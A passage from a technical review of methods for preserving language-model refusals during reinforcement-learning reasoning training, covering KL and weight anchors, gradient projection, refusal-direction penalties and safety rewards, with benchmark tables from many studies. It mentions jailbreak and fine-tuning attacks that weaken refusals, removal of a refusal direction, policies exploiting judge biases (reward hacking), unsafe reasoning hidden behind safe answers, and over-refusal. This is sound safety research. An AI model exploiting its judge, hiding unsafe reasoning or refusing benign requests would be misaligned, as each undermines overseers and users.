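He et al. first added the two penalties to PPO and trained a model to be helpful. Its win rate against the original model was 80.9% with standard PPO, 88.4% with the penalties instead of clipping, and 90.4% with both. They then built a simpler algorithm, DAR, which trains on the model's own samples with a weighted supervised loss. Each sample's weight includes the factor (π₀/π_t)^α. At α = 0.1, this factor cuts a response's weight by about 30% if the response has become 38 times as likely as it was originally.

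With Qwen2-7B, DAR beat GRPO by 15 points on summarisation, measured by win rate against the original model. On harmlessness, the only safety task, the two scored about the same, at 85.8% and 85.5%. Lowering α kept improving scores and lengthening responses, but at α = 0 responses became needlessly long and 8% never ended properly. Some weight on the original model was therefore useful in this setting, where a language model supplied the rewards and the policy could exploit its errors. The harmlessness test measured how well DAR can teach safe behaviour, but not whether a model keeps its earlier refusal behaviour when trained on something else. He and colleagues also did not test DAR in reasoning RL.

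### Evidence that RL forgets less without an anchor

The best argument for omitting the anchor is that RL already tends to stay close to the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, which rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models per method with different settings, then compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six benchmarks of earlier abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and coding. GRPO improved the new skill with hardly any change in the earlier abilities, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them, most of all in the maths runs.

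To separate possible causes of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on both good and bad answers from other models caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on the source of the responses rather than the penalty on wrong ones.

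Their theoretical explanation starts with discarding a model's wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 15% of the time, by another 5% of the time, and fails 80% of the time. Keeping only the correct answers produces a model that uses the first method 75% of the time and the second 25%, at a KL divergence of 1.6 from the original. Supervised training on a dataset that always uses the rarer method would raise the divergence to 3.0 with no gain in accuracy. Under some simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the always-correct policy closest to the original. Training with a KL penalty approaches the same policy as its coefficient β shrinks towards zero, so the KL anchor is redundant in this idealised case.

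The proof assumes that the set of policies is closed under mixing, which is generally not true of the policies a neural network can represent. The result also covers only the training prompts, so by itself it implies nothing about refusals. The six benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, but none contained harmful requests.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with larger models and more varied tasks. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on an arithmetic game, GRPO raised its score on the game by 60.4 points with no average loss on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 25.5 points with an average loss of 36.4. After training on instruction following, the average losses were 3.4 points for GRPO and 27.8 for supervised fine-tuning. Neither the KL penalty nor clipping can explain the low forgetting, because removing the penalty usually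 made little difference and these runs had no effective clipping. Even supervised fine-tuning caused little forgetting when the researchers had the model write new training examples at the start of each epoch.

#### Does divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. Lambert cites an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, but that figure comes from a small image classifier that learned to tell odd digits from even ones. For the language models, the R² was 0.71.

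Chen and colleagues tested the proposal on two small models and found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52. In some cases, higher divergence came with less forgetting. After supervised training on general knowledge, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39 but only 28.9 at 48. GRPO on the arithmetic game took the same model to a divergence of 71 without any forgetting. Developers therefore still need to test refusals when divergence on maths is low, and they can't take high divergence as proof of damage.

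In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. The argument that the anchor can be omitted because RL causes little forgetting therefore relies on the model staying close to its starting point, whereas the argument in *DAPO* for omitting it assumes that the model moves a long way. A short run on an instruction-tuned model probably resembles these forgetting studies more than a run of thousands of steps does.

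Nor do the two studies settle what happens to refusals, since neither reports harmful answers separately.

### Safety by stage in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 provides safety measurements from a large recipe without an anchor. Unlike the OLMo 2 recipe, the one in *Olmo 3* has no KL term, and it adopts DAPO's higher upper limit. Latif and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints after each stage of training, for both the reasoning model, called Think, and the ordinary assistant, called Instruct:

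| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Between SFT and the end of RL, the Think model became slightly safer on one benchmark and slightly less safe on the other. Both changes are small enough to be noise. When Latif and colleagues ran the same Instruct checkpoint twice with the same settings, its unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench were 3.0% and 3.9%.

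But RL started from the DPO checkpoint, and from there the Think model's unsafe rate fell by 4.6 points on SORRY-Bench and 2.9 on AILuminate. Comparing only the SFT and RL checkpoints would hide the increase during DPO and the recovery during RL. The pattern is the same with SORRY-Bench's own judge, which is much stricter and counted 34.9% of requests as fulfilled after SFT, 46.3% after DPO and 34.6% after RL.

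These figures rule out a large loss of safety during this RL stage, but they don't show the effect of omitting the penalty, because each stage changed both the data and the training objective. The SFT data for the 7-billion-parameter Think model included about 90,000 safety prompts, or 4% of the total, and the RL stage covered general conversation and instruction following as well as maths and code. Any of these factors could have raised or lowered the unsafe rate.

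The five RL-Zero checkpoints, which were trained with RL directly from the base model, varied as widely on AILuminate as on SORRY-Bench. The base model's unsafe rate on AILuminate was 35.4%. RL on instruction following lowered it to 13.9%, while RL on general tasks raised it to 59.3%. RL on maths raised it to 39.2%, although it slightly lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench. These models had little safety training to lose, so they are a poor test of whether RL preserves refusals.

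The developers' results include a more controlled comparison between a 32-billion-parameter Think model released after 750 RL steps and the same run continued on the same data to 2,300 steps. Over the extra steps, the model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, and its safety score, where higher is safer, rose from 68.8 to 83.6. A long run without a KL penalty can therefore make a model both safer and better at reasoning. Since the safety score rose so much, something in the training mix probably encouraged safer answers, and a run on maths alone might not have the same benefit.

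## Constraining weights and gradients instead of outputs

Clipping and KL penalties limit changes in a model's outputs only on the prompts used in the run. Developers can instead constrain the weights or gradients directly, for example by keeping the weights near their starting values or removing part of the gradient. These constraints apply to every update, even if the run contains only maths prompts. However, the evidence for these methods comes from safety training and supervised fine-tuning, not from RLVR.

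### Anchoring the weights

A weight anchor pulls the model back towards its starting weights at every update:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,g_t-\alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, g is the change that the training method proposes, α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight anchor. By the earlier Fisher-information argument, a KL penalty on maths prompts can fail to penalise weight changes that alter refusals. The weight anchor does penalise these changes, because it penalises a step of a given size equally in every direction. But it also resists a step that improves reasoning as much as a step of the same size that weakens refusals.

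Latif and colleagues used an anchor in an attempt to make VibeThinker-3B safer. This small open reasoning model derives from Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it with evolution strategies (ES), which learn from rewards without computing gradients. One update works like this:

1. The algorithm makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Each copy answers 10 training prompts, and a judge scores the answers.
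3. The algorithm averages the 30 noise patterns, with positive weights for copies that scored above average and negative weights for the others. The result is g.
4. It applies the formula above, with α = 0.0005 and λ = 10.

The training set had only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. A Claude Opus model rewarded helpful answers to the benign prompts and safe responses to the harmful ones. For harmful prompts, the final answer counted for three quarters of the reward and the reasoning trace for the rest. As in the GRPO run described earlier, training used a safety system prompt and the test did not.

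For the test, each model gave eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests, and the judge read each response in full, including the trace. The maths score is accuracy on 200 competition problems.

| Model | Training prompts | Unsafe responses | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | – | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| ES without an anchor | 30 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ES with an anchor | 30 | 9.9% | 92.5% |
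| GRPO with a KL penalty | 1,000 | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The anchored run lowered the unsafe rate to about that of Qwen2.5-3B (10.5%). The two ES runs give the cleanest comparison because they differed only in λ. The anchored model's unsafe rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than the other's (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.1).

This anchor kept the model close to an unsafe reasoning model while the reward trained it to refuse. It was meant to preserve reasoning while training changed safety, but a developer who wants to keep refusals during reasoning RL needs to preserve safety while training changes reasoning. The anchor's benefit for reasoning is also too small to measure here, since the anchored model solved one problem fewer than the original and the unanchored model solved three fewer.

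The reason the anchor improved safety is less clear. Latif and colleagues point out that it limits random movement caused by noisy rewards. They also suggest that it may preserve the internal features behind refusal, and they describe a test of this that they did not run. With these settings, each update removes 0.5% of the accumulated change. If every update pushed in the same direction, the model would have moved only 29% less than without the anchor after 150 updates, when they tested it. This restraint is mild for such a large difference in safety, so the result needs repeating.

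There are other reasons for caution. Latif and colleagues trained each model once, so the confidence interval doesn't cover variation between training runs. The same Opus model supplied the rewards and judged the test, and earlier development runs had used the same test prompts. They also didn't measure over-refusal, so the anchored model may refuse more requests of every kind. However, SORRY-Bench's own judge also showed an improvement, with the anchored model fulfilling 19.0% of harmful requests, compared with 38.5% for the original. Under the most effective of 20 rewordings, the figures were 23.4% and 58.8%. The settings for these two sets of measurements may have differed, though.

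The experiment doesn't show that a weight anchor works better than a KL penalty, because the GRPO run differed in training method, data and number of responses (19,200 instead of 90,000). GRPO made no progress on the 30-prompt set. Latif and colleagues think this is because the safety system prompt often made all eight responses in a group equally good, leaving GRPO nothing to compare. Part of its lower maths score came from unfinished responses. A fair test would compare GRPO with a KL penalty to GRPO with a weight anchor.

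An anchor may also matter less for GRPO than for ES. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that ES moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO in the same number of updates, and that the model gradually lost earlier skills. The anchor's pull is proportional to the distance moved, so at the same λ it would barely affect a typical GRPO run. Yet Latif and colleagues cite earlier work in which ES stayed closer than GRPO to the original model in KL divergence. Both findings can be true because many weight changes hardly affect the outputs. Together, they suggest that distance in weights is a poor guide to changes in behaviour.

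A more selective anchor penalizes changes to some weights more than others. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes two versions that multiply each weight's squared change by its importance to earlier tasks. Online EWC estimates importance from gradients after training on a task, while Synaptic Intelligence estimates it from the path the weights took during training. A developer could measure importance on refusals, which would leave the weights that matter less for refusals freer to learn maths, but the protection would depend on the choice of safety prompts.

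*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) describes other ways to keep a model near its starting weights during supervised training. Developers can freeze the lowest layers, pull back only the groups of weights whose updates seem to lead towards higher loss, or use LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights. The paper cites evidence that LoRA forgets less only to the extent that it learns less. It also reports that methods that reduce general forgetting did not preserve the model's ability to follow instructions specific to translation. These methods might also fail to preserve refusals.

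### Projecting gradients

Developers can remove only the part of each update that would disturb a chosen behaviour, instead of limiting all changes to the model. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to protect general ability during safety training. Its method, NSPO, is a form of GRPO, so the evidence comes from RL, but the rewards are for safety rather than reasoning.

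Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices that multiply an input vector. If W is such a matrix and the columns of K are the inputs it receives on general text, its outputs are WK. A change Δ leaves those outputs intact if ΔK = 0, since (W + Δ)K = WK. Mathematicians say that such a change lies in the null space of K. NSPO finds these changes as follows:

1. Before training, the starting model reads 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code. The algorithm records the inputs to each matrix as the columns of K.
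2. It computes KKᵀ, a much smaller matrix, and finds its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the general text uses that direction.
3. It keeps only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.0005, and collects them in a matrix Û.
4. At each RL step, it multiplies the safety gradient by ÛÛᵀ, which removes everything outside the directions it kept.

Suppose a matrix has one row with two weights, and general text only ever uses the first input. Projecting out that input's direction changes a gradient of (3, 4) to (0, 4). With a step size of 0.1, the output for a general input of (1, 0) doesn't change, but the output for a harmful request with input (0.6, 0.8) moves by 0.32. Training can still make progress because the projected gradient never points against the original one, though it can be zero.

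The protection is exact only for the recorded inputs and for directions they don't use at all. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely zero, so the threshold allows some disturbance, and Adam's rescaling of each weight's step can add more.

Niu and colleagues trained two models on about 11,000 safety prompts, with rewards from the safety classifier Llama Guard 4. The table includes W-DOOR, an earlier safety-training method, for comparison:

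| Model | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, SORRY-Bench | Accuracy, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 41.9% | 74.8% |
| with W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 37.2% |
| with NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 7.5% | 34.2% | 27.6% |
| with W-DOOR | 2.8% | 30.5% | 20.1% |
| with NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 27.1% |

On Qwen, the two methods made the model about equally safe, but W-DOOR halved its maths score while NSPO left it intact. NSPO's largest loss on a general benchmark was about three points, in Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval. None of the 14 benchmarks measures over-refusal.

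Niu and colleagues also compared NSPO with ordinary GRPO. Without a KL penalty, GRPO made the models safe but less capable. With the penalty, the models kept their abilities but lost much of the safety gain, because the reference was the less safe starting model. Niu and colleagues say that NSPO drops the KL term, although they also list a β of 0.1 in their settings. In their plots, NSPO moved the weights further than either version of GRPO, so it protected general ability by restricting the direction of change rather than limiting its size.

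#### Protecting refusals from maths updates

The same algebra can be used in reverse, to protect refusals during maths training. The starting model would process harmful requests and its own refusals while the algorithm recorded the inputs to each matrix. The algorithm would then remove from every maths gradient the components that would change the matrix's outputs on those inputs, so the maths run would need no safety prompts. As with a KL penalty on harmful prompts, the sample should also include benign requests that look harmful, and new kinds of jailbreak could still get through.

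The bigger concern is that the constraint may remove too much of the maths gradient, because harmful requests and refusals consist mostly of ordinary words and grammar that maths solutions also use. Niu and colleagues found that increasing the general sample from 500 to 2,000 examples preserved ability better but left less room to improve safety. If the method were used to preserve safety during reasoning training instead, a broad safety sample would probably slow reasoning progress. A long reasoning run may also need larger changes than safety training does.

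Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, offer a way to study this trade-off. They look for the small update that helps a target task most without exceeding a budget for drift on a separate set of reference prompts. When the limits on drift and on the size of the step both bind, the best update is proportional to

$$-(F_R+aI)^{-1}g$$

where g is the gradient of the target loss, F_R is the Fisher matrix for the reference prompts, and a is a positive number set by the budget. This is a softer version of projection. Suppose g is equally large in two directions, with curvatures of 1 and 0.0001 on the reference prompts. At a = 0.01, the update moves 100 times as far in the second direction, where the reference behaviour is less sensitive.

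Jung and colleagues use the formula to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, not for RL. They call the overlap between the target gradient and the most sensitive reference directions entanglement. If it is high, any update that helps the target also uses up the drift budget. A developer could measure the entanglement of maths gradients with refusals before a run, and if it were low, projection would cost little. They would need to repeat the measurement as training proceeds, because the formula holds only for small changes. (SAVeR2, a method discussed in the next section, also projects gradients.)

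### Holding a safety direction in place

Other methods constrain hidden states, the vectors that a network passes from layer to layer. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this during supervised LoRA training of Qwen2.5 instruction models on 10,000 reasoning examples.

To find a safety direction, they paired each of 520 harmful prompts with a stock refusal and with a compliant reply. At each layer, the direction Ŝ runs from the average hidden state for compliance to the average for refusal, scaled to length 1. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

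$$\gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\Big[(h_\ell-h_\ell^{\text{start}})\cdot\hat S_\ell\Big]^2$$

where M is the set of protected layers, and h and h^start are the hidden states of the current and starting models. Movement at right angles to Ŝ incurs no penalty. The harmful rate below is the share of 300 harmful requests that the model fulfilled, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

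| Model and measure | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, harmful rate | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% |
| 3B, GPQA | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| 3B, AIME 2024 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| 7B, harmful rate | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| 7B, GPQA | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 10.4% | 10.8% | 15.0% |

The penalty reversed the safety loss in both models. But ordinary fine-tuning had hardly improved reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would allow a large reasoning gain. After ordinary fine-tuning, most of the harmful answers in both models came from responses with extended thinking. The penalised 7B model became safer by using extended thinking less often, which is a concern because reasoning training is supposed to encourage it. The 3B model had a better outcome because its extended-thinking responses became less harmful.

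In the 3B model, training also got around a constraint that covered too few layers. Zhu and colleagues first protected layers 20 to 26, where fine-tuning had most changed how the model processed harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. Movement along Ŝ almost stopped in those layers but continued in unprotected ones, and safety didn't recover. They had to protect layers 19 to 32 to restore it. In the 7B model, protecting layers 15 to 19 was enough, and protecting too many layers made safety worse.

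Safety didn't always need protecting. Of the models and datasets tested, only these two combinations lost safety while keeping their reasoning ability. Neither of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed this pattern. Ministral 3 3B lost much of its reasoning ability but didn't become more harmful on the same test.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) protects several refusal directions per layer. It freezes the original model and trains small edits to its hidden states. The loss penalizes the squared size of the part of each edit that lies within the refusal directions, so the edits can change other features freely. It also uses supervised training.

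The main test of RefusalGuard fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples. Afterwards, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct succeeded 69% to 75% of the time with LoRA and at most 2% of the time with RefusalGuard. Similar edits without the penalty also weakened refusals, so freezing the original model wasn't enough to preserve them. But the RefusalGuard model did worse on GSM8K, scoring 67.0% against the LoRA model's 76.0%.

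One of the safety measures is hard to reconcile with the others. RefusalGuard's Llama model refused 98% of the DirectHarm4 prompts, yet 33% of its responses received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. Learning from ten harmful examples also differs greatly from thousands of steps of maths RL, which rewards long reasoning and doesn't directly teach compliance.

### Where refusal is located

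These methods work best if refusal depends on a small part of the network that reasoning doesn't need. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested how concentrated refusal is by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a less safe model with the same architecture. It used 90 harmful prompts, 30 from each of three benchmarks, that the safety-trained model refused and the less safe model answered, so copying all the weights would restore all 90 refusals.

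| Copied weights | Refusals restored, distilled Qwen 7B | Refusals restored, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All attention layers | 17 | 5 |
| All MLP layers | 63 | 42 |
| Five middle layers | 21 | 0 |
| First half of the network | 29 | 30 |
| Second half of the network | 38 | 2 |

Attention layers combine information from different tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is located mainly in the MLP layers. But the MLP layers in these models hold four to seven times as many weights as the attention layers, so this is weak evidence that refusal occupies a small region. In the Llama model, the two halves of the network restored 30 and 2 refusals on their own, far short of 90, so refusal must depend on both halves working together.

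Some MLP layers affect refusals more than others. When Zong and colleagues copied the layers in blocks of four, choosing the most helpful block each time, they chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches. But in five of the searches, adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusals. Copying all the MLP layers into the Qwen model also made it refuse 11 of 30 benign prompts that it had previously answered, so protecting these weights could preserve over-refusal along with safety.

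Earlier studies cited by Zong and colleagues found more compact structures. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removing a single direction from the hidden states, and Wollschläger and colleagues found several such directions. Wei and colleagues traced safety to about 3% of the weights.

A compact structure can still overlap with reasoning. Zhu and colleagues extracted a reasoning direction from correct and incorrect solutions and compared it with their safety direction. In the middle and later layers, the two were slightly opposed, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.13. A step of one unit towards better reasoning would therefore move the model 0.13 units away from refusal. This overlap is small, but two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.02. Zhu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan and colleagues in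 which switching off neurons involved in both functions damaged both. Refusal therefore seems partly separable from reasoning, and a constraint may be able to protect it with only a modest loss of reasoning ability.

The choice of layers is less certain. Zong and colleagues' method favoured layers 8 to 11 in a 28-layer Qwen model, while Zhu and colleagues' diagnostic selected layers 15 to 19 in another. The first identifies weights that can introduce refusal, and the second identifies where fine-tuning most changes the handling of harmful prompts. Freezing the earlier layers would preserve weights that help to produce refusals, but training could still change how later layers respond to those layers' output.

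## Adding safety prompts and safety rewards to the RL run

Developers can also add harmful requests to the training prompts and reward safe responses to them. This reward can teach caution that the starting checkpoint lacked, whereas penalties and constraints can at best preserve the caution a model already has.

DeepSeek trained on safety prompts and reasoning problems in the same run. Most published experiments instead apply safety training to a finished reasoning model. Those experiments can show that a safety reward works, but not that it would preserve refusals while a model learns maths.

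### From a judge's score to a reward

A program can check the answer to a sum but not whether a response is safe, so a judge model has to score safety. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a simple reward based on a guard model, which classifies responses as "safe" or "unsafe". The reward is the guard's probability for "safe" divided by the sum of its probabilities for the two labels. If the guard assigns 0.6 to "safe" and 0.2 to "unsafe", the response earns 0.75. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained its own safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Other recipes use a general preference model, or a large language model with written grading instructions. A judge's errors do more harm in training than in a test, because the policy learns to exploit them.

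A safety reward alone favours refusing everything, so the run also needs a reward for helpfulness. Many recipes score responses to harmful prompts with the safety reward and responses to benign prompts with the helpfulness reward. This is simple, but a benign prompt mislabelled as harmful teaches the model to refuse.

A weighted sum combines each response's safety and helpfulness scores into one reward. The weights determine how much helpfulness can make up for a lack of safety. If they are equal, a detailed answer to a harmful request (0 for safety, 1 for helpfulness) gets the same reward as a refusal (1 for safety, 0 for helpfulness).

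In GRPO, the weight of safety relative to helpfulness also depends on how much each score varies within a group. Suppose four responses have safety scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and helpfulness scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1. If the algorithm adds the scores and then normalises, the helpful but less safe response gets an advantage of +0.90, because helpfulness varies ten times as much as safety. If it normalises each score before adding them, that response gets 0, the same as the safer but unhelpful one. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the second approach, which uses an algorithm called GDPO.

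Developers can also set a limit on the unsafe rate instead of choosing a weight. If U is the policy's unsafe rate on the harmful training prompts and d is the limit, the run maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\,(U-d)$$

and adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, after each update:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(U-d)\}$$

If the limit is 2%, the measured unsafe rate is 6% and η = 5, λ rises by 0.2. λ keeps rising while the unsafe rate is above the limit and falls when the rate is below it. Safe RLHF, an older method for ordinary chat models, works this way. In principle, a constraint suits reasoning RL because the developer can state how much safety loss is acceptable and let the run adjust λ to match. But the constraint covers only the prompts in the mix and the harms that the judge can detect.

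### Harmful prompts alone teach refusal

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) briefly fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on about 3,600 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, then applied GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001. In early runs that used only harmful prompts and rewarded only safety, the reward soon stopped rising, responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. This reward gave the model no incentive to reason, since an apology, an irrelevant remark and a blank response all counted as safe.

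Their final recipe, TARS, mixes harmful and harmless prompts, 2,000 in total. Some of the harmful ones come from an automated search for attacks that worked on the fine-tuned model. The harmless ones include ordinary instructions and requests that only look harmful. The reward for a response is

$$r=f\times\begin{cases}r_s & \text{if the prompt is harmful}\\ r_h & \text{if it is harmless}\end{cases}$$

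where f is 1 if the response has the right format and 0 otherwise. To compute r_s, a moderation model scores the answer from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. A preference model supplies r_h.

Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. As the share rose, the model resisted more attacks but refused more benign requests and reasoned less. At the same level of refusal, TARS made models more resistant to attacks than supervised training, DPO, or RL without reasoning traces did. Adding the harmless prompts that look harmful reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe.

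Using the preference model to score responses to harmful prompts produced a similar trade-off but a narrower range of outcomes, so a developer who wanted more safety could increase it less. Heavier fine-tuning before RL also narrowed the range, because it made the model's responses less varied.

TARS shows that a balanced mix can prevent a collapse into refusal. It provides little evidence about protecting refusals during a long maths run, because the small model's RL mix had no maths or code problems.

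### RL against supervised safety training

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, tested whether RL makes finished reasoning models safer than supervised training does. Both methods used prompts from STAR-1, a small safety dataset. The supervised version imitated STAR-1's written reasoning, which comes from DeepSeek-R1. The RL version wrote its own responses, and a general reward model scored the reasoning and answer together. The algorithm, REINFORCE++, includes a KL penalty. Higher is better in every column:

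| Model | AttaQ safety score | AIR-Bench refusal rate | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 46.3% |
| with supervised training | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| with RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| with supervised training | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| with RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

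RL did better on both safety tests, but the margin on AttaQ was only 0.02 to 0.03. The choice of supervised data made a larger difference. SafeChain, another safety dataset, lowered Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. STAR-1 raised the average AttaQ score by 0.39 for the distilled Qwen model but by only 0.02 for Granite-4.0-Tiny, a model from a different family. RL avoids some of this dependence on the dataset because the model learns from its own responses.

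Jia and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty (entropy) at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a reasoning trace may change direction. They ran the same traces through the distilled model before and after each kind of training. On unsafe prompts, average entropy fell from 0.24 to 0.12 with supervised training and to 0.09 with RL. On maths problems, it fell from 3.12 to 2.73 with supervised training but only to 3.00 with RL. This suggests that RL made the model more decisive about harmful requests without making it much less exploratory in maths.

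The study doesn't include an over-refusal test, and AIR-Bench treats every refusal as safe. The RL models might therefore have scored better just by refusing more.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, provide a test of over-refusal. They trained finished reasoning models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 benign prompts with DAPO. A response to a harmful prompt earned 1 if it was safe, and a response to a benign prompt earned 1 if it was safe and not a refusal. Their objective has no KL term. The table gives the share of safe responses to plain harmful requests (StrongREJECT) and to jailbreaks unlike those in training (Fortress), and the share of benign XSTest requests that the model answered:

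| Model | StrongREJECT | Fortress | Benign requests answered | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 40.1% | 49.6% | 91.2% | 51.9% |
| with STAR-1, supervised | 98.1% | 69.0% | 73.6% | 49.0% |
| with DAPO | 95.6% | 66.4% | 95.2% | 50.2% |
| with Self-ReSET | 97.5% | 82.4% | 96.4% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2% | 48.9% | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| with STAR-1, supervised | 100.0% | 72.9% | 87.6% | 46.0% |
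| with DAPO | 99.5% | 62.7% | 98.5% | 60.0% |
| with Self-ReSET | 100.0% | 77.2% | 96.4% | 62.3% |

Ordinary DAPO made the models much safer without increasing over-refusal, and it barely affected maths performance. The supervised models were slightly safer but refused far more benign requests. Part of that difference may arise because the two methods used different prompts. The safety tax of supervised training also seems to depend on the settings. STAR-1 lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score by 14 points in this study but did not lower it in the one by Jia and colleagues.

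Fortress shows how poorly a safety reward can generalise. After DAPO, Qwen3-8B was safe on nearly all plain requests but failed on more than a third of the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Self-ReSET tries to cover more of the ways in which a model can go wrong:

1. A guard model reads each reasoning trace token by token and marks where it first becomes unsafe.
2. The algorithm cuts the trace there and stores the beginning in a buffer.
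3. Later, the model has to continue from that unsafe beginning, and it earns the reward only if it ends with an acceptable answer.

Because the buffer keeps only recent failures, the training examples change as the model changes. For the models in the table, the method scored 14 to 16 points higher than DAPO on Fortress. It did less well against H-CoT, an attack that hides a harmful aim in benign-looking reasoning. The distilled Qwen model withstood that attack 23.5% of the time, compared with 3% after DAPO.

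### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

TARS and Self-ReSET reward only the final answer, so a response with a dangerous reasoning trace can still earn full reward. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that such rewards can leave unsafe reasoning largely intact, so it scores the trace and the answer together.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAVeR²* with Beyond Safe Answers, a benchmark that grades reasoning traces and answers separately. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the TARS recipe gave a safe answer 92% of the time, but its reasoning passed only 29% of the time, barely more than the untrained model's 25%. Ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward scored 99% on answers and 27% on reasoning, while the SAVeR² model scored 99% and 78%.

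SAVeR² splits the safety reward into four parts. GPT-4o scores whether

- the reasoning identifies the risks in the request,
- the response is free of harmful content, including in its reasoning,
- the reasoning and the answer reach the same conclusion about safety, and
- the answer offers useful, safe advice besides refusing.

The four scores have equal weight. For each prompt, a second language model writes guidelines in advance, such as a list of harmful details to look for. These guidelines lowered the average gap between GPT-4o's scores and human scores from 0.16 to 0.10. With them, GPT-4o agreed with human graders 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the part. That is good for a judge, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may still have systematic biases. A policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias even when overall agreement is high.

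Before RL, the model learns the desired form of reasoning from 100 examples. Sun and colleagues then choose prompts of moderate difficulty, because training wasn't stable with randomly selected prompts. The RL mix contains maths, code and general reasoning problems along with the safety prompts. SAVeR² is therefore closer to a mixed reasoning run than the other experiments, but it starts from finished reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters and trains them for at most 160 steps.

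#### Resolving conflicts between gradients

The reasoning problems have another use. At each step, the algorithm computes one gradient for safety, g_s, and one for reasoning, g_r. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves safety will lower the reasoning reward. SAVeR² replaces g_s with the closest vector that doesn't conflict:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\ g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

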